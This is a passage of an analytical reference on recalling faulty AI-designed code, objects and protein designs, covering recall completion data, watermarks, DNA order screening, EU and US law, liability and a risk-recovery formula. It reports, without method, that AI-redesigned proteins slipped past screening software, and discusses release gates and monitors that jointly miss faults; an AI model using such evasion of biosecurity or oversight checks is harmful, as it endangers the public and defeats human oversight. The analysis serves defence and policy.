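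## What if the design becomes a physical or biological object?

Correcting a design file does not correct the objects already built from it. Somebody has to find each one and repair, replace or destroy it. But objects take time and money to make, and the companies that make and sell them can check and record them along the way.

### From file to object

Suppose an AI system designs a plastic brake lever for bicycles. The lever passes its release gate, a computer simulation of how much force it can take. But the simulation assumed room temperature, and the plastic turns brittle in frost. A factory makes 50,000 levers from the file. People can still act at four points:

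1. **The design tool.** The company that runs the AI system can record which model version produced the design, and warn users if it learns that the simulation was wrong.
2. **Manufacture.** The factory can test samples in a freezer, mould a serial number into each lever and record which version of the file each batch came from.
3. **Sale.** Shops can record who bought a lever, and stop selling it after a warning.
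4. **Use.** Owners can inspect the lever, stop riding or fit a new one.

One change to the file corrects all 50,000 levers before manufacture, but the same correction takes up to 50,000 separate repairs after the sale. A lever printed at home has no batch record, serial number or receipt, so a recall can reach the person who printed it only through a public warning or the website that supplied the file.

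### Why a digital mark may not survive manufacture

A watermark is usually placed in details that don't affect how a design works, and manufacturing tends to lose them. A watermark might move points on the lever's surface by a hundredth of a millimetre, but a printer that builds in layers a fifth of a millimetre thick can't reproduce shifts that small. A larger mark might survive, but it could also weaken the lever.

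Chips have a similar problem. Engineers describe a circuit in code, which design software turns into a layout of physical components. The watermark by Choi and colleagues stores part of its message in variable names, which have no counterpart in silicon. Design software also routinely replaces one piece of logic with an equivalent one.

A serial number linked to a signed record is more dependable than a digital pattern that has to be recovered from a piece of plastic. The record might show that lever 18,204 came from batch 7, that batch 7 was made from a file with a particular hash, and that a particular model version produced the file. If the lever snaps, an investigator can find the rest of the batch and look for other designs from the same model. But counterfeiters can copy serial numbers, and the record exists only if the factory keeps it.

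### What firmware can correct in chips and machines

Firmware is software stored in a device, and its maker can often update it after the sale, but the circuits of most chips are fixed. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor turned out to give wrong answers to some divisions, so Intel had to offer replacements and took a charge of $475 million. Modern processors also have microcode, a layer of internal instructions that the maker can change. A microcode update can work around some faults of this kind, though it often slows the processor.

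An update can also come too late. In 2024, Intel found that some of its desktop processors were requesting too high a voltage, which gradually damaged them. New microcode lowered the voltage but could not repair chips that were already damaged, so their owners needed replacements.

The same distinction applies to machines:

| Fault in the design | What new firmware can do | What needs replacing |
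|---|---|---|
| A motor's speed limit is set too high | Correct the limit | Any motor that has already worn out |
| A robot arm's joint cracks under full load | Limit the load until the repair | The joint |
| A temperature sensor fails in frost | Stop the machine when readings disappear | The sensor |
| A brake lever snaps in frost | Nothing | The lever |

In the second and third rows, firmware gives the owner time to arrange a repair, but the machine does less work until then. If the fault is in the update mechanism, even a simple software correction may need a technician.

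### How many recalled vehicles get repaired?

Vehicles provide some of the best data on the reach of a physical recall. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes completion rates. Each rate is the number of vehicles the manufacturer has repaired, or inspected and found sound, divided by the number recalled, excluding those reported as exported, stolen or scrapped. This can overstate a recall's reach, because a stolen or exported car may still be on the road with the fault.

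The weighted average completion rate for vehicles recalled from 2012 to 2022 was 65.8%, according to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026). One reason many recalled vehicles go unrepaired is that manufacturers struggle to find the owners. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with open recalls might not be receiving its notices. In older recalls, up to 30% of unrepaired vehicles change owner or address each year.

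The task is harder still without a register of owners. For tyres, child seats and other equipment, the yearly averages in NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) range from about 5% to 57% for recalls from 2021 to 2024, while vehicles recalled in 2024 averaged 73.4%. NHTSA attributes the gap mainly to vehicle registration, which makes it easier to get owners' details. Like owners of child seats, owners of the AI-designed brake lever would be harder to trace than car owners.

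Delay also matters. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) found completion rates of roughly 80% when manufacturers had a remedy ready within 60 days, but roughly 50% when it took more than a year. Waiting may not account for the whole difference, because the huge Takata air bag recalls involved both parts shortages and old cars, whose owners are less likely to respond to any recall.

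Those recalls also indicate that a determined effort can get most of the affected vehicles repaired. *Opportunities to Improve Repair Rates for Recalled Vehicles* (2024), from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes how manufacturers contacted owners at least monthly and offered them loan cars, towing and mobile repairs. The manufacturers reached a completion rate of almost 80%.

### Remote updates and visits to a dealer

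Most vehicle recalls require a visit to a dealer, but a growing number need only an over-the-air software update. About 40% of owners give inconvenience as a main reason for not completing a recall, according to 网通社's *美国NHTSA推进车辆召回机制改革，将OTA升级作为提升修复率核心路径* (2026), a Chinese news report on an NHTSA conference. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said there that remote fixes usually reach high completion rates. In 2024, Tesla corrected a fault in the tyre-pressure monitors of about 700,000 cars before the formal recall notice came out.

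About 6.8 million of the 29 million vehicles recalled in 2024 had a fully or partly remote remedy. Tesla made 5.1 million of them, so its recalls are a good place to look for the effect. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* gives results after eight quarters of reporting, and the table compares Tesla's with the broader figures.

| Group of recalls | Completion rate |
|---|---|
| All vehicles recalled 2012–2022, weighted average | 65.8% |
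| Newer vehicles in general | About 87% |
| Takata air bags | Almost 80% |
| Tesla's five largest recalls on the list | 96.5% to 99.7% |
| Tesla's seven smaller recalls on the list | 69.4% to 88.7% |

The list doesn't record which repairs were remote. The pattern is what we would expect if the five large recalls needed only an update and most of the others needed a visit, but it doesn't prove this. NHTSA warns against comparing recalls, because the age of the vehicles and the supply of parts also affect the results. Tesla's cars are fairly new, so it is better to compare its recalls with the 87% for newer vehicles. On that basis, remote repair might add 10 to 13 percentage points, much less than the gap between Tesla's large recalls and the average for all vehicles.

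Even a very high repair rate can leave many vehicles faulty. The largest Tesla recall on the list covered about 1.1 million cars and repaired 99.3% of them, leaving roughly 7,700 unrepaired.

Some software faults in cars still require a trip to the dealer. AutoSoftToday's *May 2026 Automotive Software Recall Summary* (2026) explains that dealers often have to calibrate or physically check driver-assistance and air-bag systems after changing their software. Manufacturers also issued three repeat recalls in May 2026, covering 43,782 vehicles, which shows that a completed repair doesn't always fix the fault.

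### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Medical devices that contain AI give some evidence of how soon faults appear after approval, though it is indirect because people, rather than AI, may have designed the devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025, *JAMA Health Forum*) matched 950 such devices with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recall database.

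Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, in a total of 182 recall events. Of these, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of the device's clearance for sale, about double the rate reported for all devices that took the same regulatory route. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, which led to 109 of the events.

That route, known as 510(k), does not require a company to test its device on people in a forward-looking study. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. At that ratio, if companies recalled 3% of devices with reported validation, they would recall about 8% of otherwise similar devices without it.

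This is a good reason to test devices on patients before approval, but it doesn't prove that testing would have prevented the recalls, because companies that skip validation may be less careful in other ways too. The researchers counted each pairing of a recall and a device as an event, so one fault shared by five devices could account for five of the 182 events. The study may also undercount problems, because it leaves out software updates that companies did not label as recalls. Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that the US health department was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

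Publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch products quickly. Another possibility is that their devices are more widely used, which gives people more chances to find a fault.

The study does not report what share of recalled units the companies repaired, so we cannot compare the completion rate with that of vehicles. When the study ended, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. Lee and colleagues propose either requiring forward-looking tests or issuing clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data. A lapsed clearance could stop new sales without proof that the device is faulty.

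A remote update may correct a device's later measurements, but it doesn't change earlier results. If a scanner has been missing tumours for six months, the hospital also has to find the patients it scanned in that time. It needs records of which software version produced each result to do this.

### Watermarks and order records for protein designs

An AI tool can design a protein, but a laboratory usually needs DNA that encodes the protein to make it. Many laboratories order DNA from specialised companies. According to *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, DNA synthesis is a key choke point because it turns a digital design into physical instructions.

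Researchers have proposed watermarking the designs. *FoldMark* (2024) hides a message in the three-dimensional structures that protein models generate. With messages of fewer than 16 bits, its detector recovered nearly every bit in most tests, and the mark had little effect on the quality of the structures. Accuracy generally fell as messages lengthened towards 32 bits. Fifteen bits can distinguish 32,768 identifiers, more than enough to record a model version.

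But this message is in a computer file that describes the protein's shape. A customer who orders DNA needs to send only a sequence, and the resulting protein folds according to physics, regardless of any small adjustments in the file, so the watermark would probably not be detectable in the protein itself. The watermark could still help if a synthesis company asked for the original design file, but a customer who wanted to hide the design's origin could refuse or send an altered file.

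A record of orders would avoid this problem, because it doesn't depend on a mark in the product. If a company keeps each customer's name, the date and the sequence, it can recheck old orders when its screening software improves, and contact customers about any it should not have filled. But many customers consider their sequences trade secrets. Storing only a hash of each sequence would better protect those secrets, but the company could then search only for exact matches and could not run new screening software on old orders.

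Some laboratories can make what they need with their own equipment, without placing an order. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) describes efforts to have equipment makers screen their customers as well.

### The screening software that needed a patch

Synthesis companies use software to check whether an order encodes a known protein of concern. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025), a Microsoft-led study, tested whether such software would still recognise these proteins after AI tools had redesigned them. The software failed to flag thousands of the redesigned versions.

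The researchers then worked with the software's providers on a patch. GlobalSpec reports that the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. The danger was predicted by computer, so it is unclear how the proteins would behave in reality.

The patch is also limited to variants of proteins already known to be harmful. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre says that predicting which new synthetic proteins might be dangerous is a significant future challenge. The software helps only where companies use it. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) notes that most screening is still voluntary and that standards vary between providers.

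This response updated the software that checks DNA orders, but it did nothing about DNA that companies had already delivered. Its advantage is that nobody had to find the design files. A file on a memory stick may never be found, but its owner still has to get past the updated software to order DNA from a company that uses it.

### Which harms are irrecoverable?

Some harm is irrecoverable, meaning that a recall can't reverse it or can't catch up with it. There are four main reasons:

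| Reason | Example | Measures that still help |
|---|---|---|
| The artifact copies itself | A computer worm spreads from machine to machine | Patching machines it has not reached, cutting connections, an off switch |
| It acts before anyone detects it | A faulty controller lets a turbine spin too fast and wrecks it in seconds | A separate mechanical speed limiter, a small first stage |
| It spreads information that nobody can withdraw | Strangers download other people's tax returns | Limiting access beforehand, stopping further leaks, warning the victims |
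| It kills or permanently injures | Takata air bags killed 27 people in the United States | Testing before release, halting sales, repairing the remaining units |

Each repair brings the recall of an ordinary product closer to completion, but an artifact that copies itself can spread faster than people remove it. Suppose each copy makes an average of 0.2 new copies a day, and a recall then removes 10% of all copies each day. The total still grows by 8% a day, because 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. If the recall removes 20% a day, the total shrinks by 4% a day, but a few copies that nobody can reach may start the spread again. Reaching 95% of copies, which would be excellent for a car recall, could therefore achieve very little.

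Protecting machines that the artifact hasn't reached may therefore matter more than cleaning those it has. When the WannaCry worm spread around the world in May 2017, computers with a patch Microsoft had released two months earlier were safe from its main method of attack. The worm also had an accidental off switch. It checked a web address before spreading, and the outbreak slowed sharply after a researcher registered that address.

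When harm happens in seconds, the most useful protection doesn't depend on detecting the fault. A mechanical limiter can stop a turbine from spinning too fast even if nobody knows its controller is faulty. Starting with a small rollout helps only if the first turbine fails well before the others would.

A dangerous design stays harmful once other people have a copy. The *Science* study raised this problem too, because a full account of how proteins got past the screening software could have helped others do the same. The researchers had the software patched before they published. Microsoft describes this as a cybersecurity-style response and says it also involved a modified form of peer review.

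A recall can't undo deaths, but it can prevent later ones if the harm comes gradually. A Takata air bag that a dealer replaces can no longer injure anyone. A harmful organism that spreads by itself would be much worse, because it could kill people, multiply and travel far before anyone noticed it. Order screening might be the last chance to stop it easily. After its release, the main defences would be treatment, vaccines and isolation.

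## Who is obliged to monitor and recall?

Most screening of DNA orders is voluntary, as are many of the measures for software. Where the law requires monitoring and recall, the duty falls mainly on the company that sells the finished product, whether a person or an AI wrote its code. An AI company has almost no legal duty to follow up on code that its model wrote for someone else.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

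The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to software and connected devices that companies supply in the EU as part of their business. It also covers free software if the maker earns money from it in another way, such as by selling support at a profit.

The reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026. When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has to:

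1. send an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA within 24 hours;
2. describe the flaw, and what users can do about it, within 72 hours;
3. send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround.

It must also tell the affected users. Similar deadlines apply to severe security incidents, and the rules cover products that were on sale before the law took effect.

The reporting period begins only when the maker becomes aware of the attack. Suppose TaxDesk's owner finds the missing ownership check during a review and sees no sign that anyone has exploited it. The owner doesn't have to report it, and the 49,999 other owners may not hear about it.

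The main duties start on 11 December 2027. A maker will then have to:

- keep a machine-readable component list that covers at least the top-level dependencies;
- test its product regularly, fix flaws without delay and normally provide security updates free of charge;
- publish a description of each flaw once a fix is out;
- support the product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time than that;
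- check the components it takes from others, including free ones, and report any flaws to whoever maintains them;
- correct, withdraw or recall a product that doesn't meet the requirements.

The component list may be less useful in a recall than it sounds. If TaxDesk uses a web framework that uses shelf-upload, a list of top-level dependencies could lawfully omit shelf-upload. ENISA also notes that makers must give the list to the authorities on request but don't have to publish it, so TaxDesk's customers can't insist on seeing it.

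The duty to fix flaws also covers code that the SBOM does not list. The 80 lines that an AI system wrote into TaxDesk have no entry in any SBOM, but TaxDesk's owner would have to repair them because they are part of the product. The duty to report a flaw to a component's maintainer is little help, because the 80 lines have no maintainer and nothing in that rule clearly requires the owner to tell the AI company.

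National authorities can order a company to correct a product. If the company fails to, they can ban sales, withdraw the product from the market or recall it from users. They can also act against a product that meets every requirement but still poses a significant risk, for example to people's health. This power matters for artifacts that pass a release gate but turn out to be dangerous. Fines for breaking the main rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

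### The AI Act's marking rule leaves out code

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect their origin. This requirement applies from 2 August 2026 for new systems and from 2 December 2026 for those already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

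The rule doesn't apply to source code. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude code, comments integral to it, software libraries and configuration files. The marks are meant to stop AI content from deceiving people, and code is mainly for computers to process. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

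The law firm William Fry thinks documentation that a coding tool writes separately from the code would still need a mark. On that view, if an AI system wrote both the shelf-upload library and its manual, the system's provider would have to mark the manual but not the library.

Providers also don't have to mark engineering designs that stay with a limited group of professionals inside the companies that supply and use the AI system. For example, a brake lever that one company designs and makes in-house would probably need no mark.

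A mark that fully complies with Article 50 of the EU AI Act may show only that AI produced the text. The European Commission does not require a full record of where content came from and how it changed. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the Commission, treats marks that carry longer messages as outside the scope of Article 50. Identifying the model version for a recall requires such a message. Puccetti also found that no single method meets all the Act's requirements. If a mark survives heavy editing, someone can change the text and still attribute it to the AI company, and marks that are hard to forge are easy to remove.

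Anthropic's decision to watermark Claude Code's output may therefore go further than the law requires, at least for the code itself. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* points out that Anthropic also marks text for users outside the EU, which the Act doesn't require. By contrast, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported that OpenAI's watermarking focused on images and audio.

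A voluntary code of practice gives companies an agreed way to comply. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories at the end of July and 266 by 18 November. Of the 266, 103 signed the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek and xAI are not on the list, but companies that don't sign still have to comply in some other way. More signatures would do little to help recall the upload code, because the underlying duty doesn't cover source code.

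### AI systems and the models behind them

The AI Act's rules on monitoring and corrective action also cover AI systems, but not the code and designs those systems produce. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have to collect data on how the systems perform in use and report serious incidents. They will also have to correct, disable, withdraw or recall faulty systems.

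These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed the main ones in July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The EU didn't explicitly postpone the separate chapter on monitoring, but in practice monitoring should start on the same dates, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the EU postponed the rules that define them. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. Makers can keep selling an older type of system under the old rules if they don't significantly change its design.

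A general coding assistant would not normally count as high-risk, and the upload library isn't an AI system. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about the general-purpose model behind such an assistant, evaluate the model, require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and impose fines. Its AI Office can also order the withdrawal or recall of AI systems under its supervision, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. None of these powers covers code that a model has already written.

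### The United States

The United States has no general federal law like the Cyber Resilience Act. From 2022, federal agencies had to obtain statements from their software suppliers about secure development practices, and could also ask for an SBOM. The White House's Office of Management and Budget withdrew this government-wide policy in January 2026. Each agency now sets its own requirements based on its view of the risk, and can still require an SBOM in a contract.

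Medical devices have stricter rules. Since March 2023, companies seeking FDA clearance or approval for a device with software and an internet connection have had to submit a software bill of materials (SBOM) and a plan for monitoring and fixing vulnerabilities. They must also supply patches after the sale. The FDA can order a recall if there is a reasonable probability that a device will cause serious harm or death.

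These rules probably wouldn't cover the hospital's tool for passing scans between departments, because US law generally doesn't treat software that only stores or transfers medical images as a medical device.

### Who has no duty?

The table shows who would have to act on the upload fault under the Cyber Resilience Act once its main duties apply.

| Person or organisation | Position under the Act | Who could still act |
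|---|---|---|
| Volunteer who publishes a free library | Outside, if the library earns no money | Companies that sell products containing it |
| Contributor to someone else's open-source project | Outside | The project, or companies that use it |
| Registry or code-hosting site | Outside, if it only hosts the code | The registry, by choice |
| Foundation that supports open-source software | Light duties and no fines | The project's developers |
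| Company that closes down | Must warn authorities and users beforehand | Users, if they can change the code |
| Firm with a tool only for its own staff | Outside | The firm |
| Online service that people use through a browser | Generally outside | Its operator, under other security and privacy laws |
| Foreign company that sells in the EU | Inside | Its importer also has duties |
| Maker of a product sold before 11 December 2027 | Reporting duties only, unless someone substantially modifies it | The maker, by choice |

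TaxDesk's owner has the full set of duties if it sells TaxDesk as a program that customers install. If customers only visit a website, the browser exception may mean that the Act does not apply, even though the same 80 lines would leak the same tax returns.

The AI Act also has gaps. It places no duties on people who use AI privately. It covers AI companies outside the EU if they offer their systems in the EU or if people use the output there, but incidental use that a company couldn't foresee does not by itself bring the company under the Act.

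### Why liability alone deters too little

A company that had to pay for all the harm its code caused would have a good reason to monitor that code without an order from a regulator. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explains why companies often don't pay in full. Some can't afford to, and others are never sued because the victims don't notice the harm or can't trace it.

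Suppose Shelf Software could pay €50,000 for a security review that cuts the chance of a major leak from 2% to 0.5%. The leak would do €10 million of harm, so the review prevents €150,000 of expected harm and is well worth its cost. But the company has only €1 million, and there is only a 20% chance that victims would trace the leak to it and win in court. The review therefore saves the company an expected €3,000 (1.5% × 20% × €1 million). Even if the victims were certain to win, it would save only €15,000.

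A regulator could order every software company to buy the review, but regulators usually know less about each product than its maker does. A company whose worst leak would do €1 million of harm would have to spend €50,000 on the review to prevent €15,000 of expected harm. Regulation also costs money even when nothing goes wrong, whereas courts deal only with harm that has happened.

Shavell's analysis supports using both regulation and liability. A regulator can set a minimum that makes sense for nearly everyone, and liability then gives companies with unusually dangerous products a reason to do more, if they can pay damages.

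Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, describe another problem that can arise even when companies are rich. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took too little care, but it may not know how much care a court will demand.

For example, suppose the ideal amount of testing is 20 hours. The twentieth hour costs €100 and prevents €100 of expected harm. Another €1,000 of expected harm remains, but further testing would cost more than the harm it prevented. The company thinks a court might require anything from 0 to 40 hours, with every amount equally likely. The twentieth hour then lowers its chance of being liable for the remaining €1,000 by 2.5 percentage points, which saves it about €25. The hour also prevents €100 of harm that the company would have a 50% chance of paying for, which saves another €50. The total saving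 of €75 is less than the €100 the hour costs, so the company stops testing too soon.

If the company instead expects the court to require between 18 and 22 hours, the same hour reduces its chance of liability by 25 percentage points. The hour is then worth about €300 to the company, so it tests for longer than it should.

A compulsory minimum helps in the first case by ruling out very low levels of care. Kolstad and colleagues conclude that it should be lower than it would be without liability, because liability already pushes companies to take some care. Their argument seems to fit AI-written code well, since courts have had little chance to decide how thoroughly a programmer should review a model's work.

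The EU is moving towards such a combination. Its new product liability directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including software, even if they weren't careless. The Cyber Resilience Act notes that this liability can arise when a manufacturer fails to provide security updates. A cyclist who falls when the brake lever snaps could claim under the directive. The people whose tax returns leaked probably couldn't, because the directive doesn't compensate for a loss of privacy alone. They would have to find out about the leak first and then rely on data-protection law.

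### The developer, the programmer and the operator

In the upload case, the model developer, the programmer who ships the code, and the company that runs it can each do something the others can't.

| | Model developer | Programmer | Company that runs the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest fault to detect | A flaw the model repeats for many customers | A missing check in one project | Unusual requests in its own logs |
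| Copies it can reach | None directly, but it can warn its customers | Those it still maintains | Its own, immediately |
| Who pays for a leak today | Rarely the developer | Sometimes, depending on the contract | Usually the operator, along with the victims |
| Ability to pay | Often high | Often low | Varies widely |

The party that can find the repeated flaw most cheaply therefore has the least legal reason to look for it. Suppose that, without a warning, each of the 50,000 owners would have to spend €500 to find the missing check, or €25 million altogether. If the model developer spent €100,000 testing the upload code its model typically writes, it could tell customers what to look for. Each owner might then need only €50 for an agent to check the application, and the total would fall to €2.6 million, including the testing. These figures are invented, but testing a model for repeated flaws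 does seem cheap. Kordonsky and colleagues needed only about 20 sample applications to learn which flaws a model tended to produce.

This is a good argument for requiring model developers to warn customers about flaws their models often repeat, but a weaker one for making them pay for every leak. The operators know that TaxDesk keeps strangers' files together and that everyone at the hospital is allowed to see every scan, but the developer doesn't. If the developer paid for everything, programmers and operators would have less reason to test the code themselves.

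A duty to warn could also backfire if it covered only flaws that a developer already knew about, because developers could most easily avoid it by not looking for flaws. The Cyber Resilience Act partly solves this problem for product makers, because it requires regular tests as well as reports, and reporting alone doesn't increase a maker's liability. Model developers could have similar duties for the kinds of code their customers request most often. They would have to word their warnings carefully, since warnings could help attackers just as public patches do.

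## How much of the remaining risk do these measures recover?

A good recall of the upload library might recover roughly half of the remaining risk, but for some other harms the share is close to zero. The share depends mostly on when somebody finds the fault, how many copies a recall can reach and how soon the owners fix those copies. The formula below combines these quantities. It is an illustration made for this reference and does not come from a published study.

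### The harm left after a recall

Suppose 50,000 copies of shelf-upload go into use on the same day. Each would leak files at a constant rate for T days, after which its owner would replace it anyway. Somebody finds the fault on day D, and a fix comes out immediately. A recall can reach a share r of the copies. Owners of the reachable copies install the fix at a constant rate λ, so the same fraction of the remaining faulty ones disappears each day. The harm left, as a share of the harm with no response, is:

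[D + r(1 − exp(−λ(T − D)))/λ + (1 − r)(T − D)] / T

The part in square brackets is the average number of days for which a copy leaks:

- D is the time before anyone knows about the fault, when every copy leaks.
- r(1 − exp(−λ(T − D)))/λ covers the copies that the recall can reach. After t more days, a share exp(−λt) of them still has the fault. Adding up this share from day D to day T gives the average time that a reachable copy leaks while it waits for the fix, and multiplying by r spreads this over all copies.
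- (1 − r)(T − D) covers the copies that the recall can't reach, which leak for the rest of their lives.

Dividing this average by T, the number of days of leaking if nobody responds, gives the share of leaking that remains. The recovered share is one minus that, or r(T − D − w)/T, where w is the average wait for the fix among reachable copies.

λ is easier to express as a half-life, the time in which half of the reachable copies get the fix. λ is 0.693 divided by the half-life. The table uses two median delays from *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* as half-lives: 110.6 days for projects without Dependabot and 10.4 days for those using its version updates. T is 1,000 days throughout.

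| Case | D | r | Half-life | Average days of leaking | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0.8 | 110.6 days | 407 | 59% |
| Faster fixes | 100 | 0.8 | 10.4 days | 292 | 71% |
| Every copy within reach | 100 | 1 | 110.6 days | 259 | 74% |
| Later discovery | 500 | 0.8 | 110.6 days | 722 | 28% |

In the starting case, the 407 days consist of 100 before discovery, 127 from reachable copies and 180 from unreachable ones. If every reachable copy got the fix on day 100, the recovered share would still be only 72%, so the faster fixes in the second row already provide nearly all the benefit possible from speed. Any further gain has to come from finding the fault sooner or reaching more copies.

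A discovery on day 100 would be early for an accidental flaw. The median npm vulnerability took 59 months, or about 1,800 days, to get a fix. If nobody finds a flaw within the 1,000 days, the measures recover nothing. If the copies stayed in use for ten years and somebody found the flaw on day 1,800, the recovered share would be 37% with the starting reach and speed.

### What each measure changes

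Component lists and records of origin raise r, the share of copies that are eventually fixed, by helping owners find copies they didn't know about. Owners still have to fix the copies they find. If they find 90% of the copies and eventually fix 80% of those, r is 72%.

The value of r could be much lower for the 80 lines that an AI system wrote separately into each application. If labels were the only way to find the code, and they identified 10% to 20% of the applications, the recovered share would be at most 7% to 15%, using the starting values of D and the half-life.

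Monitoring lowers D. Finding the fault on day 10 instead of day 100 would raise the recovered share from 59% to 66%. Automatic updates raise λ, and they may also raise r by fixing copies whose owners would never have acted.

A staged rollout reduces the number of copies exposed before D. The formula leaves out this effect because it assumes every copy starts on the same day. In the earlier example, the first 500 applications had a 22% chance of revealing the leak. If they reveal it, the other 49,500 never get the faulty version, and the recovered share is at least 99%. If they don't, the share is 59%, as before. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the average recovered share is about 68%.

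A recall team with little time should probably start with the most widely used artifacts. In the Maven study, the median vulnerability affected nine other projects and the largest affected 4,386. The top 1% of vulnerabilities (nine of them) accounted for 38.6% of all cases in which a project depended on a vulnerable library.

### Which inputs come from data?

| Input | Basis | Likely effect on the 59% |
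|---|---|---|
| T = 1,000 days | Assumed | A longer life would raise it |
| D = 100 days | Assumed | Too high, because accidental flaws often take years to find |
| r = 0.8 | Assumed | Unclear, but probably too high for code without a name |
| Half-life of 110.6 days | Measured in 993 cases | Too high, because some projects take far longer than the formula implies |
| Constant rate of harm | Assumed | Too high if attacks increase after the announcement |

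The exponential curve describes real updates poorly. With a half-life of 10.4 days, only about 0.2% of reachable copies would still need the fix after 90 days. In the Maven study, 31% of the projects with version updates took more than 90 days.

This matters because the recovered share depends on the average wait, and a few very slow projects can raise an average without affecting the median. The largest group in the study had 1,012 adoptions of quiet fixes that came out before disclosure. Those projects took about 329 days on average to adopt the fix, whereas a half-life of 110.6 days implies an average of 160. If the average wait is 329 days, the recovered share falls from 59% to about 46%. (The true figure would be slightly higher, because some waits may extend beyond the 1,000 days.)

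The data are even less informative about reach, because the Maven study has adoption dates for only 3.8% of its cases. If none of the other projects ever installed a fix, r would be 0.038 and the recovered share would be about 3%. If all of them eventually did, at the slower speed in the table, the recovered share would be 74%. The study can't narrow this range much.

A recall can also increase the harm from copies it doesn't fix, because a public patch shows attackers where the flaw is. In the starting case, the recall would do more harm than good if each faulty copy leaked more than about 2.9 times as fast after the announcement as before. With the faster fixes, the limit would be about 4.7 times. This assumes attackers wouldn't have found the flaw by themselves.

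### Theft during installation

Fixing installed copies recovers almost none of the risk when the harm is immediate. If a malicious package steals a developer's passwords within a minute of installation, removing it three hours later protects only people who haven't installed it yet.

Replacing the stolen passwords can still prevent some misuse. If the attackers would have used them at a steady rate over ten days, replacing them after two days prevents 80% of the misuse. But an attacker who logs in within an hour can do the damage before the owner hears of the theft.

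Waiting to install new releases works much better here. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro studied. If each release would have done equal harm, the cooldown recovers 88% of the risk for users who wait, or 44% overall if half of all users wait.

The assumption of equal harm is rough. Santos-Grueiro included only one or two packages from campaigns that hit many, so the count doesn't reflect the size of each attack. The count also leaves out undiscovered attacks, which probably makes the cooldown look more effective than it is.

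### One event that nobody can reverse

The formula adds up many small harms, so it can be badly wrong when a single event would be catastrophic. Suppose any of the 50,000 copies of an artifact could start an epidemic, and let m be the expected number that would do so with no response. If the copies act independently, the chance of at least one epidemic is about 1 − exp(−m).

The recall in the starting case reduces m by 59%, but the effect on the chance of an epidemic depends on how large m was to begin with:

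| m with no response | Chance of an epidemic with no response | Chance with the recall | Share of the risk recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 59% |
| 1 | 63% | 33% | 47% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 98% | 2% |

In the last row, the recall prevents about six of the ten expected triggers, but any one of the remaining four is enough to cause the disaster. Reaching most of the copies therefore helps little if almost any copy can cause it.

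The results in the table also depend on somebody finding the fault on day 100 without an epidemic to reveal it. If the epidemic is the first sign, the recall comes too late, even in the first row. Only prevention reduces the risk in that case, and a gate that halves the chance of releasing the artifact halves the risk.

### When the gate and the monitor miss the same faults

People often estimate the combined miss rate of two checks by multiplying their miss rates, which is valid only if the checks miss faults independently. For example, if a release gate and a monitor each miss 10% of faults, and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%.

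Suppose 80 out of 1,000 faults break rules that nobody wrote down. The gate and the monitor both check only for violations of written rules, so they miss all 80.

| Type of fault | Number | Gate misses | Monitor misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks an unwritten rule | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Other | 920 | 20 | 20 | About 0.4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | About 80 |

The gate and the monitor each miss 10% of all faults, but 8% get past both, eight times the 1% expected from multiplying the two miss rates. Of 100 faults that get past the gate, the monitor therefore finds only about 20 instead of 90. If all faults do equal harm and a recall recovers 59% of the harm from each fault the monitor finds, recalls recover about 12% of the harm from all 100.

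Making the monitor better at catching ordinary faults would barely change this result. The upload fault is one of the 80 because a monitor built from the same specification as the gate would also have no ownership rule to check.

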